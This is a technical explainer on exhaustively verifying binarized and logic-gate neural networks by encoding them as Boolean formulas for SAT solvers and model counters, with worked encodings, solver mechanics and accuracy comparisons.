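# Searching a neural network completely for harmful inputs with SAT solvers and model counters

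## The question in Boolean terms

Neural network verification aims to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some set, or to find an input for which it fails. Most work in the field deals with networks that compute with real numbers or floating-point approximations of them. A smaller line of work deals with networks whose inputs, outputs and internal signals are all single bits. Such a network is a logic circuit, so it can be translated exactly into a Boolean formula, whose variables are each true or false. SAT solvers, which are general-purpose programs for such formulas, can then search for an input that makes the network do something forbidden. If a solver finishes without finding one, this proves that none exists. Related programs called model counters compute or estimate the number of such inputs.

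The usual alternative is red-teaming, in which people or automated attacks try inputs and check the network's outputs. Red-teaming works on networks of any size, but when it finds no harmful inputs, the network may be safe or the testers may have missed them. A completed Boolean search can determine which is true, but so far only for small networks.

### Circuits, formulas, SAT and #SAT

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that maps input bits to output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 (true) when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate flips its single input. The wires form no loops, so the input bits determine every other value in the circuit.

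SAT solvers usually take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. Each clause excludes the assignments that make all of its parts false. For example, (a OR b) excludes the case where a and b are both false, and (NOT a OR NOT b) excludes the case where both are true. Together, these two clauses are equivalent to a XOR b and leave two of the four possible assignments of true and false to a and b. Adding (a OR NOT b) and (NOT a OR b) excludes the remaining two.

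SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true. A solver returns "SAT" along with an assignment that works, or "UNSAT" if there is none. #SAT, or model counting, is the problem of finding how many assignments work. The two-clause formula above is SAT with a count of 2, and the four-clause formula is UNSAT with a count of 0. No known algorithm is fast on every SAT problem. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. #SAT is at least as hard, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

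### Binarized neural networks

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a function to the sum. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained networks in which every weight and every activation (a neuron's output value) is +1 or -1. Each neuron outputs +1 if its sum is zero or more, and -1 otherwise. They designed the networks to save memory and power, not to make verification easier. The loss of accuracy was small on easy tasks. Their best binarized network misclassified 0.96% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, against 0.94% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best binarized network misclassified 10.15% and the best ordinary one 7.62%.

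When inputs and weights are all +1 or -1, the product of an input and its weight is +1 if the two are equal and -1 if they differ. A neuron therefore counts the inputs that equal their weights and compares the count with a threshold. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a neuron with five inputs, one of them a constant. Three of the five equal their weights, which is at least half, so the neuron outputs 1. A condition of the form "at least k of these bits are true" is called a cardinality constraint, and every neuron in a binarized neural network (BNN) evaluates one.

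BNNs used in practice also contain some real numbers. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) uses networks with a rescaling step, called batch normalization, between the sum and the sign. Because the weighted sum of the bits is a whole number, the rescaling can only move the threshold, reverse the comparison or, in a degenerate case, make the output constant. Inputs such as pixel brightnesses are also whole numbers, and each fits in eight bits.

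### The query as one formula

Write x for the input bits and y for the output bits. The search for a harmful input is then a single formula:

network(x, y) AND domain(x) AND behaviour(x, y)

The predicate network(x, y) is true exactly when y is the network's output on x. The predicate domain(x) limits the search to the inputs of interest, and behaviour(x, y) defines what is forbidden. An input x is harmful if it is in the domain and behaviour(x, y) is true for the network's output y.

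Verification papers more often state the problem the other way round, as a property that should hold for every input. In the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the problem is to decide whether, for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)), where f is the network, P a condition on inputs and Q a condition on outputs. The query is the negation, that some x satisfies P but f(x) violates Q, so UNSAT means the property holds. The specifications in the field's annual competition also define counterexamples, and a tool proves a network correct by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

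Many questions about a network can be put in this form. To test whether small changes can fool an image classifier, Narodytska and colleagues took as the domain every valid image whose pixels each differ from those of a given picture by at most some ε, and as the behaviour any label other than the right one. Cheng and colleagues asked whether a traffic-sign network could classify one image as both a priority road sign and a stop sign, each with high confidence. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied networks that an attacker has trained to react to a hidden mark in the picture. They fixed the pixels of the mark, left the others free, and took the attacker's chosen label as the behaviour. To test whether two networks are equivalent, one can encode both in the same formula and add the condition that their outputs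 differ on the same input.

In all of these cases, someone could write the forbidden behaviour as a condition on bits. The formula contains no other information about harm, so an UNSAT answer rules out only inputs that are in the encoded domain and meet that condition.

### A four-bit example

Take four input bits, x1 to x4, and two neurons:

h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2]

h2 = [x1 - x3 + x4 ≥ 1]

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The bits are 0 and 1 instead of -1 and +1, which changes only the thresholds. Input x4 has weight 0 in neuron h1, and x2 has weight 0 in h2, which sparse BNNs allow. The forbidden output is h1 AND h2, and the domain is all 16 inputs.

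| x1 x2 x3 x4 | x1 + x2 + x3 | h1 | x1 - x3 + x4 | h2 | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | no |
| 0011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | -1 | 0 | no |
| 0111 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1001 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 1010 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
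| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |
| 1100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |
| 1101 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **yes** |
| 1110 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **yes** |

Each neuron outputs 1 on eight inputs, and both do so on exactly four: 1100, 1101, 1011 and 1111.

If the domain is restricted to inputs with x1 = 0, h1 can be 1 only when x2 and x3 are both 1. But with x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the sum in h2 is at most 0, which is below its threshold. The query is therefore UNSAT, and this argument rules out all eight inputs without trying any of them. Solvers depend on such deductions because trying every input is impractical for much larger networks.

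### Three questions

Deciding whether a harmful input exists is SAT, and on the full domain a solver may return 1101 or any of the other three harmful inputs. Listing every harmful input is a different task. Counting them is #SAT, and the answer here is 4. Since the input bits x fix all the other values y, each harmful x belongs to exactly one satisfying assignment of x and y together, so counting inputs gives the same number as counting assignments.

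Baluta and colleagues divide the count by 2 to the power of the number of input bits to get the probability that a uniformly random input is harmful. In the example, this is 4/16, or 25%. They suggest weighted counting for other distributions, since real inputs are seldom uniform.

The list also answers the other two questions, but it can be far too long to write out. If a 100-bit domain held 2^60 harmful inputs, the list would have about a billion billion entries, too many to be of much use, even though they would make up less than one in a trillion of the domain's inputs.

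Baluta and colleagues argue that counting bad inputs is more informative than checking whether one exists. They consider the existence of a bad input unsurprising, because training is a statistical process and designers promise good behaviour only with high probability. This argument is fair for accidental errors but less persuasive when an adversary picks the input, because an attacker needs to find only one that is harmful.

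### Soundness, completeness and failed attacks

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verification method as sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and as complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in a finite amount of time. If a complete search of the query finishes, it either returns a harmful input or proves that the domain contains none. But finishing can take longer than anyone will wait, and a solver that runs out of time leaves the question unanswered.

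The terms "sound" and "complete" are used in different ways, which causes confusion. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. By that definition, an attack program that reports "safe" whenever it finds no harmful input is complete, because it will find none when none exists, but unsound, because it can miss one that does. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies the same two words to the translation into a formula, which is sound if it misses no behaviour of the network and complete if it adds none. An added behaviour is the less serious error, since it may lead the solver to a false harmful input, but running the network on that input reveals the mistake. If a behaviour is missing, the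 solver may return UNSAT even though a harmful input exists.

A failed attack does not prove that a network has no harmful inputs, because that is a claim about every input in the domain. One example is enough to prove that a harmful input exists. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes inferring that no harmful input exists from a fruitless search as confusing a heuristic's failure with a universal quantifier. In the 100-bit domain above, a billion random tries would have a 99.9% chance of missing all 2^60 harmful inputs.

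Attacks that follow the network's gradients do much better than random tries, but they can also fail. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to be robust around most given points while planting ten known errors in each. They then ran a gradient attack from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and a standard set of other attacks. The attacks together missed 206 of the 260 planted errors, although each input had only 10 to 75 numbers. Because the training deliberately hid these errors, this ratio does not show how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks.

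The same benchmark also showed that three well-known verifiers wrongly reported some of these networks as safe. Two of them did so because a shared software library contained a wrong assumption about one type of layer, which shows that a verifier can give wrong answers even when its method is sound in theory.

Networks that use floating-point numbers have a further problem, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 can equal 0 or 1 depending on the order. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in the real-number model but misbehave on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the misbehavior. A count of bits is the same in any order, so a Boolean formula can describe the deployed network itself, provided that the deployed program also compares whole numbers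 with whole-number thresholds.

### Where the approach came from

Dijkstra (1970) observed in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception for finite sets of inputs, where one can test them all. The table above covers all 16 inputs, but this is infeasible for a BNN with 1,000 input bits, which has 2^1000 possible inputs, as Cheng and colleagues note.

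Chip designers have the same difficulty with their circuits, and SAT solvers became one of their standard tools. Designers commonly use a combinational miter, which joins the circuit under test to another circuit that checks it. The combined circuit has a single output bit that should always be 0, and a solver searches for an input that makes it 1. Biere's *KIT50 keynote* also lists bounded model checking among the milestones of SAT solving. This method unrolls a hardware design or a program for a fixed number of steps and searches those steps for an error.

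Neural networks were for some time hard to translate into Boolean formulas because their arithmetic is not Boolean. According to Narodytska and colleagues, a 2010 attempt by Pulina and Tacchella had to approximate the neurons' smooth functions with straight pieces, and handled about 20 hidden neurons. BNNs need no such approximation. Narodytska and colleagues translated BNNs with 500 neurons in their internal layers into CNF, which they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. Their formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. Cheng and colleagues released an independent translation in October 2017, while the paper by Narodytska and colleagues was under review. They applied the chip designers' method directly. They turned each neuron into a hardware module, added the forbidden behaviour as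 another module wired to the network's inputs and outputs, and used existing circuit-design software to convert the resulting miter into a SAT problem.

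## Turning a network into a Boolean formula

A SAT solver takes clauses as input, so a trained network must first be translated into clauses. One usually writes the network as a Boolean circuit, then writes each gate as a few clauses. Turning gates into clauses takes little computation and works the same way for every network. Turning the network into gates depends on how its designers built and trained it, and this step largely determines how big the formula gets and how much accuracy they lose.

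### From gates to clauses

A CNF formula over the input bits alone can express a circuit's output, but it can be enormous. The XOR of n bits needs 2^(n-1) clauses, or more than 500 million for 30 bits, because each clause has to mention every bit and so excludes only one assignment.

Tseitin's method avoids this growth by introducing a new variable for the output of each gate. For a gate c = a AND b, it adds three clauses:

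(NOT c OR a), (NOT c OR b), (c OR NOT a OR NOT b)

The first two clauses exclude the cases where c is true but an input is false, and the third excludes the case where both inputs are true but c is false. An OR gate also takes three clauses, and an XOR gate takes four. A NOT gate takes none, since the other clauses can use the negated variable. The XOR of 30 bits now takes 29 gates and 116 clauses, and in general the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates.

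The input bits determine the value of every new variable, so adding these variables does not change the number of solutions. If the formula only requires a gate's output to be true, one can drop the clauses that force the output variable to be true when the gate evaluates to true. This makes the formula smaller without changing whether it is satisfiable, but it can change the number of solutions.

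### Binarized neurons as counting circuits

Narodytska and colleagues start from a neuron that still contains real numbers. Its inputs x_j and weights a_j are +1 or -1, and it computes

y = Σ a_j x_j + b

z = α(y - μ)/σ + γ

and outputs 1 if z is at least 0. The second line is batch normalization. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y from training, and training also sets the other constants, b, α and γ. If α is positive, solving z ≥ 0 for the weighted sum gives

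Σ a_j x_j ≥ μ - b - σγ/α

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the right side up to a whole number C doesn't change the output. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the right side is rounded down instead. If α is 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ.

Suppose that m of the n inputs equal their weights. The weighted sum is then m - (n - m), or 2m - n, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when m is at least k = (n + C)/2, rounded up. An input with weight +1 counts towards m when it is true, and one with weight -1 counts when it is false, so the condition that m is at least k is a cardinality constraint.

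In an example from the same paper, a neuron has two inputs with weights +1 and -1, and b = -0.5, α = 0.12, μ = -0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side of the inequality is about -1.27, which rounds up to -1, giving k = 1. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least one of x1 and NOT x2 is true, which makes it an OR gate with one negated input.

The output layer computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. To encode this, Narodytska and colleagues compare the classes in pairs. Subtracting one class's weights from another's cancels the weights that are equal, leaving a cardinality constraint on the inputs whose weights differ.

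Practical encodings of "at least k of n bits are true" describe a circuit that counts the true bits. The obvious encoding instead uses clauses that require at least one true bit in every set of n - k + 1 bits, which takes about 10^29 clauses for 50 of 100 bits. *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* (Sinz, 2005) introduced two of the circuit-based encodings.

One of Sinz's circuits is the sequential counter, which goes through the bits in order and keeps a running total. Its variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i bits are true:

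r(i, j) = r(i-1, j) OR (bit i AND r(i-1, j-1))

In words, either the total had already reached j, or it had reached j - 1 and the next bit is true. For n inputs and a bound b, this encoding uses about n·b extra variables and a small multiple of n·b clauses.

The neuron h2 = [x1 - x3 + x4 ≥ 1] from the four-bit example shows the whole procedure. Its bits are 0 and 1, so -x3 equals (NOT x3) - 1, and the condition becomes x1 + (NOT x3) + x4 ≥ 2. At least two of the three must be true. Let p mean that at least one of x1 and NOT x3 is true, and q that both are. Then h2 is true if q is true, or if x4 and p are both true. Tseitin's method gives these clauses:

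| Definition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = x1 OR NOT x3 | (NOT p OR x1 OR NOT x3), (p OR NOT x1), (p OR x3) |
| q = x1 AND NOT x3 | (NOT q OR x1), (NOT q OR NOT x3), (q OR NOT x1 OR x3) |
| h2 = q OR (x4 AND p) | (NOT h2 OR q OR x4), (NOT h2 OR q OR p), (h2 OR NOT q), (h2 OR NOT x4 OR NOT p) |

On input 1101, x1 is true and x3 is false, so q is true and the clause (h2 OR NOT q) forces h2 to be true. On input 1010, x3 is true, so q is false. Since x4 is also false, the clause (NOT h2 OR q OR x4) forces h2 to be false. Both results match the earlier table. The other neuron, h1, is true when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are true, and encoding it takes another ten clauses of the same form. Two single-variable clauses, h1 and h2, encode the forbidden behaviour and bring the query to 22 clauses.

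For larger bounds, sorting the bits takes fewer variables and clauses than keeping a running total. A comparator is a small circuit that outputs the OR and the AND of two bits, which puts a true bit ahead of a false one. Enough comparators in the right arrangement put all the true bits first, so output number k is true exactly when at least k inputs are. Such a sorting network takes on the order of n·log²n variables and clauses, according to *CNF Encodings of Cardinality Constraints Based on Comparator Networks* (2019). In *Cardinality Networks*, Asín, Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras (2011) reduced this to about n·log²b with a circuit that sorts only as far as the bound b requires. For 1,000 inputs and a bound of 500, n·log²b is about 80,000, compared with 500,000 for the running total's n·b. For a bound of 5, the two are about equal.

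Sinz's other circuit counts the true bits in binary and is even smaller. The table compares encodings of the constraint "at most k of n bits are true" when that constraint must hold. A neuron needs more clauses because its output can be true or false, and the formula has to define both cases.

| Encoding | Extra variables | Clauses | Clauses for 50 of 100 bits | Unit propagation detects every violation |
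|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid every set of k + 1 true bits | 0 | one per set | about 10^29 | yes |
| Sequential counter | (n - 1)k | 2nk + n - 3k - 1 | 9,949 | yes |
| Cardinality network | about n·log²k | about n·log²k | thousands | yes |
| Binary counter | at most 2n - 2 | at most 7n - 3 log n - 6 (log n rounded down) | 676 | no |

The smallest encoding is not always the best one, as the last column shows. Unit propagation is the solver's fastest deduction. When all parts of a clause but one are false, it sets the last to true. Once k bits are true, unit propagation alone sets all the others to false with a sequential counter, whereas with a binary counter the solver may have to search to derive this.

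It is now less clear how much this matters. In *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) found encodings with about 4n clauses when k is much smaller than n, and about 2n when k is smaller still. These lack the full propagation property, but one was competitive on some benchmarks, so they doubt that the property is essential for speed. The savings mostly don't carry over to BNNs, because a binarized neuron's threshold is often near half its number of inputs, and for such large bounds Sinz's binary counter is still the smallest known encoding. Using a solver that accepts cardinality constraints directly avoids choosing an encoding, and training the network to have mostly zero weights lowers n.

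The networks that Narodytska and colleagues translated classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 71% of rotated digits and 70% of digits on a photographic background. The researchers also reduced each grey pixel to a single bit at the input, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Networks trained as logic gates

A logic gate network (LGN) is already a circuit. Each unit takes two bits from the previous layer and outputs one, so it computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits. These include AND, OR and XOR, their variants with negations, copying or negating one input, and always outputting 0 or 1. In 2022, Felix Petersen and co-workers introduced a way to train such networks.

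Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. The wiring is random and never changes, and training only chooses the gates. Gradient descent cannot choose between discrete gates, so during training the signals are numbers between 0 and 1 and the gates become arithmetic. For example, a AND b becomes a·b. Each unit has 16 trainable weights, which a softmax function turns into probabilities p_g, and its output is the average over all 16 gates:

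output = Σ p_g · g(a, b)

After training, the designer replaces each unit with its most probable gate. The final layer has one group of bits for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most 1s.

The replacement can go wrong even for a single unit. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) describe a unit with probability 0.4 for "copy a", 0.3 for "copy b" and 0.3 for "a OR b". On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. The standard rule picks "copy a", which outputs 0 on input 01. They propose learning the four entries of the unit's truth table separately and rounding each at 0.5, which gives OR here. This also reduces the trainable parameters per unit from 16 to four.

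Rounding errors can also add up across units that each look nearly certain, as Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Suppose the output is the sum of 1,000 units, each with probability 0.99 for "always 0" and 0.01 for "always 1". The sum is 10 during training and 0 after rounding. In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, one small network reached 64.6% accuracy when the gates were rounded only at the end of training. Fixing all the gates partway through and continuing to train the rest of the network raised this to 66.4%.

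This rounding reduces accuracy but does not weaken a proof, as long as the designer deploys the rounded network and the formula describes it. The rounded network is simple to translate, because Tseitin's method needs at most four clauses per gate and only the class totals still require counting.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested how well a SAT solver handles such formulas. They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets of records about people, such as credit applicants and law students. They encoded each number in a record as a row of bits, each showing whether the number passes a certain threshold, and gave each category its own bit.

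Kresse and colleagues checked properties that compare two inputs, so each formula contained two copies of the network. For fairness, the inputs had to agree in everything except a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. A violation was a pair in which the network classified the first input with confidence above a set level and gave the second a different label. Confidence means the winning class's share of all the 1s in the final layer. For robustness, the categorical features had to match and each numerical feature could differ by a few thresholds. The researchers repeated the query at different confidence levels to find the lowest level, to within 0.05, at which no such pair exists.

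The fairness searches finished within the eight-hour limit for every dataset except German Credit, where models with more than 100 gates per layer generally timed out. The number of gates does not explain the timeouts, since a COMPAS model (predicting reoffending) with 300 gates per layer took under 10 seconds per query. A German Credit model with 150 gates per layer has only 450 gates, so two copies of it need at most 3,600 clauses, plus those for the confidence and the class comparison. Kresse and colleagues suspect that the number of numerical features and the number of classes matter, but leave the question open. On the Adult dataset (about income), enlarging the final layer slowed the solver much more than enlarging the earlier ones.

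These proofs cover every pair of well-formed inputs, including people who appear in no dataset. But some of the proofs apply to no input at all. When Kresse and colleagues allowed larger shifts in the Adult robustness test, no input could reach the lowest safe confidence level. They found this by running a separate solver query for an input with that confidence.

For comparison, the paper cites earlier work on ordinary networks of similar accuracy for the Adult and German Credit tasks, where a straightforward encoding gave an answer for only one network within three days.

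### Truth-table networks

A lookup table with K inputs can represent any Boolean function of K bits, so LGNs, whose units have only two inputs, are the special case K = 2, as Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) note in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. Encoding such a table takes at most 2^K clauses, one for each row, which is practical for small K but infeasible if a whole network is treated as one table.

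*Truth Table Net*, or TTnet (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024), uses larger tables without training them directly. It builds an image network from small filters that each take at most 16 bits and output one. Each filter is a tiny ordinary neural network with real-valued weights, so it trains in the usual way. Since 16 bits have only 65,536 combinations, one can run the trained filter on all of them and record the outputs. For up to 12 bits, a standard algorithm then finds the smallest CNF for the table, and for up to 16 bits a compact one can still be found. In the paper's example, a filter with four input bits and 20 weights outputs 1 on only one of the 16 combinations, so four single-variable clauses describe it completely.

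The table exactly replaces the filter because it covers every possible input. An LGN unit changes its behaviour when the designer rounds it to one gate, whereas a TTnet filter already outputs single bits before the conversion.

Benamira and colleagues measured how often TTnet classifies test images correctly. They also measured its verified accuracy, which is how often it provably still does so when each pixel can change by any amount up to some limit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. These networks used tables with nine input bits.

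| Images and largest pixel change | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s |

No query timed out. The BNNs in their comparison, using a solver adapted to them, took 0.11 to 0.18 seconds per image. Their verified accuracy was lower than TTnet's for the smaller pixel changes and higher for the larger ones. In a separate comparison, a leading verifier for ordinary networks took 96 seconds on average for MNIST and 175 for CIFAR-10, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TTnet. Benamira and colleagues point out that this is not a like-for-like test, because the competition behind those benchmarks compares verifiers and TTnet is a different network. The result supports choosing an architecture with verification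 in mind, but it does not make existing networks any easier to check.

The networks in the table that were fast to verify are poor at recognizing CIFAR-10 images. With 12-bit tables, TTnet reached 70.75% accuracy, but its circuit had 189 million gates. A version with 1.2 billion gates reached 84.63%, but its first layer used floating-point numbers, so a purely Boolean formula could describe only the layers after it.

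### Expanding ordinary arithmetic

TTnet keeps some conventional arithmetic in its last layer, which computes a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. In the larger of two MNIST networks, this layer needs about 2.9 million gates, compared with 188,000 for the rest of the network.

A Boolean circuit can do any arithmetic on whole numbers of fixed length. The basic component is the full adder, which takes three bits and outputs their total as a two-bit number. The low bit is the XOR of the three inputs, and the high bit is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. A row of full adders adds two binary numbers as one does by hand, carrying from column to column. To multiply two numbers, the circuit adds shifted copies of the first, one for each 1 in the binary form of the second.

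A full adder turns three bits into two, so adding many bits takes about as many adders as there are bits. A binarized neuron with 100 inputs adds 100 bits, which takes 93 full adders, or about 500 gates at five per adder. If the inputs and weights are instead eight-bit numbers, and half the bits in the weights are 1s, each input contributes four shifted copies of its eight bits. The neuron then adds 3,200 bits, which takes about 16,000 gates. If both numbers in a multiplication are variable, as in parts of a language model, the circuit must provide for every possible shifted copy and is larger still.

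Narodytska and colleagues note that their approach extends in principle to weights of several bits, but they expect formula size to be an even greater problem there. The advantage would be accuracy, since networks that use eight-bit whole numbers are usually almost as accurate as those that use floating-point numbers.

Floating-point arithmetic also runs on circuits, so one could expand it the same way. Benamira and colleagues use an estimate of about 1,000 gates for each 32-bit addition or multiplication. At that rate, the 100-input neuron takes about 200,000 gates, and the formula is valid for only one order of additions.

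Most verifiers for ordinary networks avoid this work by treating the numbers as real numbers, and so ignore rounding errors. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* using the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to a neuron's sum. With real numbers, the function never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

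Eight leading verification tools for ordinary software, which take floating-point rounding into account, did poorly on neural networks written in C. On 912 test programs with known answers, the tools gave the right answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at once. Exact reasoning about floating-point networks is therefore possible in theory but barely works today, even for networks far smaller than those in common use.

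### When the formula matches the deployed program

The formula for a BNN matches the deployed program only if both use the same whole-number thresholds. If the program still computes batch normalization in floating point, the two can disagree when the exact threshold is so close to a whole number that a rounding error moves it across that number.

Fieldhouse and Tang turned each gate of a trained LGN into one or two standard chip components, added a tree of adders to compute the class totals, and simulated the resulting chip design. A formula generated from the same list of components would describe the chip's logic exactly.

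The conversion of raw data into bits needs the same care. If the formula starts from the bits, its proof covers every raw input only if the conversion program is correct and produces only bit patterns in the encoded domain. Kresse and colleagues sorted each number in the German Credit data into one of five ranges, so the network receives the same age input for any two applicants whose ages fall in the same range.

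### What the Boolean routes cost in accuracy

CIFAR-10 gives the clearest comparison because many groups have used it. The best ordinary network that Courbariaux and colleagues cited in 2016 classified about 92.4% of the test images correctly.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| BNN of Courbariaux and colleagues | 89.9% | not given |
| Original LGN design, largest version, as Benamira and colleagues report it | 62.1% | 5.1 million |
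| LGN of Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) | 60.1% | not given |
| Best medium-sized convolutional LGN in Gerlach's tests (2026) | 71.4% | not given |
| Larger convolutional LGN from 2024, as Rüttgers and colleagues report it | 85% | under 29 million |
| TTnet, 12-bit tables | 70.8% | 189 million |
| TTnet, 12-bit tables and floating-point first layer | 84.6% | 1.2 billion |

The losses are much smaller on MNIST, where Fieldhouse and Tang's LGN reached 98.0% and the larger TTnet 98.3%. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, TTnet reached 41.6% with a floating-point first layer, while later BNNs have reached roughly 70% to 75%, according to Benamira and colleagues. Bacellar and colleagues, who favour lookup-table networks, acknowledge that nobody has yet shown these can fully replace large image networks or transformers, the architecture behind language models.

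The networks in the CIFAR-10 table are also much larger than those that solvers have handled easily, so the high accuracies and the short solving times come from different networks. The LGNs of Kresse and colleagues had at most 900 gates, and the TTnets with fast proofs for CIFAR-10 classified no more than half the images correctly.

### Searching a stand-in

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network's accuracy could train a Boolean network to imitate it and search the Boolean network instead. If the solver finds a harmful input, the designer can run the original network on it to check whether it is harmful there too. An UNSAT answer is much less useful, because it rules out harmful inputs only for the Boolean network.

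The difference in accuracy between two networks is a lower limit on how often they disagree. If one classifies 92.4% of the test images correctly and the other 71.4%, they must give different answers on at least 21% of the images. Networks with equal accuracy can also disagree, since they may make different mistakes.

To apply the proof to the original network, one would have to show that the original has no harmful inputs where the two networks differ. Proving that they agree on the whole domain would be enough, but this requires a formula for the original network, which the designer wanted to avoid. TTnet can check each filter this way by trying all its inputs, but a whole network has too many inputs for this. Measuring agreement on a sample would not be enough either, because two networks that agreed on 99.99% of a 100-bit domain would still differ on about 10^26 inputs, any of which could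 be harmful in the original.

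## How a solver finds a harmful input or proves that none exists

Once the network, the domain and the forbidden behaviour are in one formula, any SAT solver can search it. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They give some variables trial values and work out what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, they add a clause that excludes the combination of trial values that caused it, so one contradiction can rule out a huge number of inputs.

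### Conflict-driven clause learning

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe CDCL as three procedures: branching, propagation and clause learning. In more detail, a solver repeats these steps:

1. Branch: pick a variable that has no value yet and give it one. A common rule favours variables that took part in recent conflicts.
2. Propagate: look for clauses in which every part but one is false, and set the last part to true. Each new value can trigger further deductions.
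3. Check for a conflict, which is a clause whose parts are all false. If there is none, go back to branching. If there is none and every variable has a value, the answer is SAT.
4. Learn: trace the conflict back through the deductions to the choices that caused it, and add a clause that forbids this combination of choices.
5. Jump back: undo choices until the new clause forces a value, then propagate again.

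Suppose a solver has made 40 choices when it meets a conflict, and only the third choice, a = 1, and the fortieth, b = 1, caused it. The solver learns the clause (NOT a OR NOT b), which excludes every assignment with a = 1 and b = 1, a quarter of the total. It then undoes choices 4 to 40 in one jump and keeps a = 1, so the new clause forces b to 0.

A learned clause follows logically from the formula, so adding it removes no solutions. If a conflict occurs when there are no choices left to undo, the formula is contradictory and the answer is UNSAT. The search always ends, because each conflict permanently excludes at least one combination of choices and there are finitely many combinations.

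### The four-bit example

In the earlier example, an input is harmful if both neurons output 1. When x1 = 0, h1 outputs 1 only if x2 = x3 = 1, but h2 outputs 1 only if x3 = 0, so no input with x1 = 0 is harmful.

A solver reaches the same conclusion by propagating through the clauses. The table uses the variables p and q from the encoding of h2. The encoding of h1 has a similar variable, s, which means that x1 and x2 are both true.

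| Clause | Values already set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (NOT q OR x1) | x1 false | q false |
| (NOT h2 OR q OR p) | h2 true, q false | p true |
| (NOT p OR x1 OR NOT x3) | p true, x1 false | x3 false |
| (NOT s OR x1) | x1 false | s false |
| (NOT h1 OR s OR x3) | h1 true, s false, x3 false | conflict |

The solver made no choices, so this conflict proves that no harmful input has x1 = 0.

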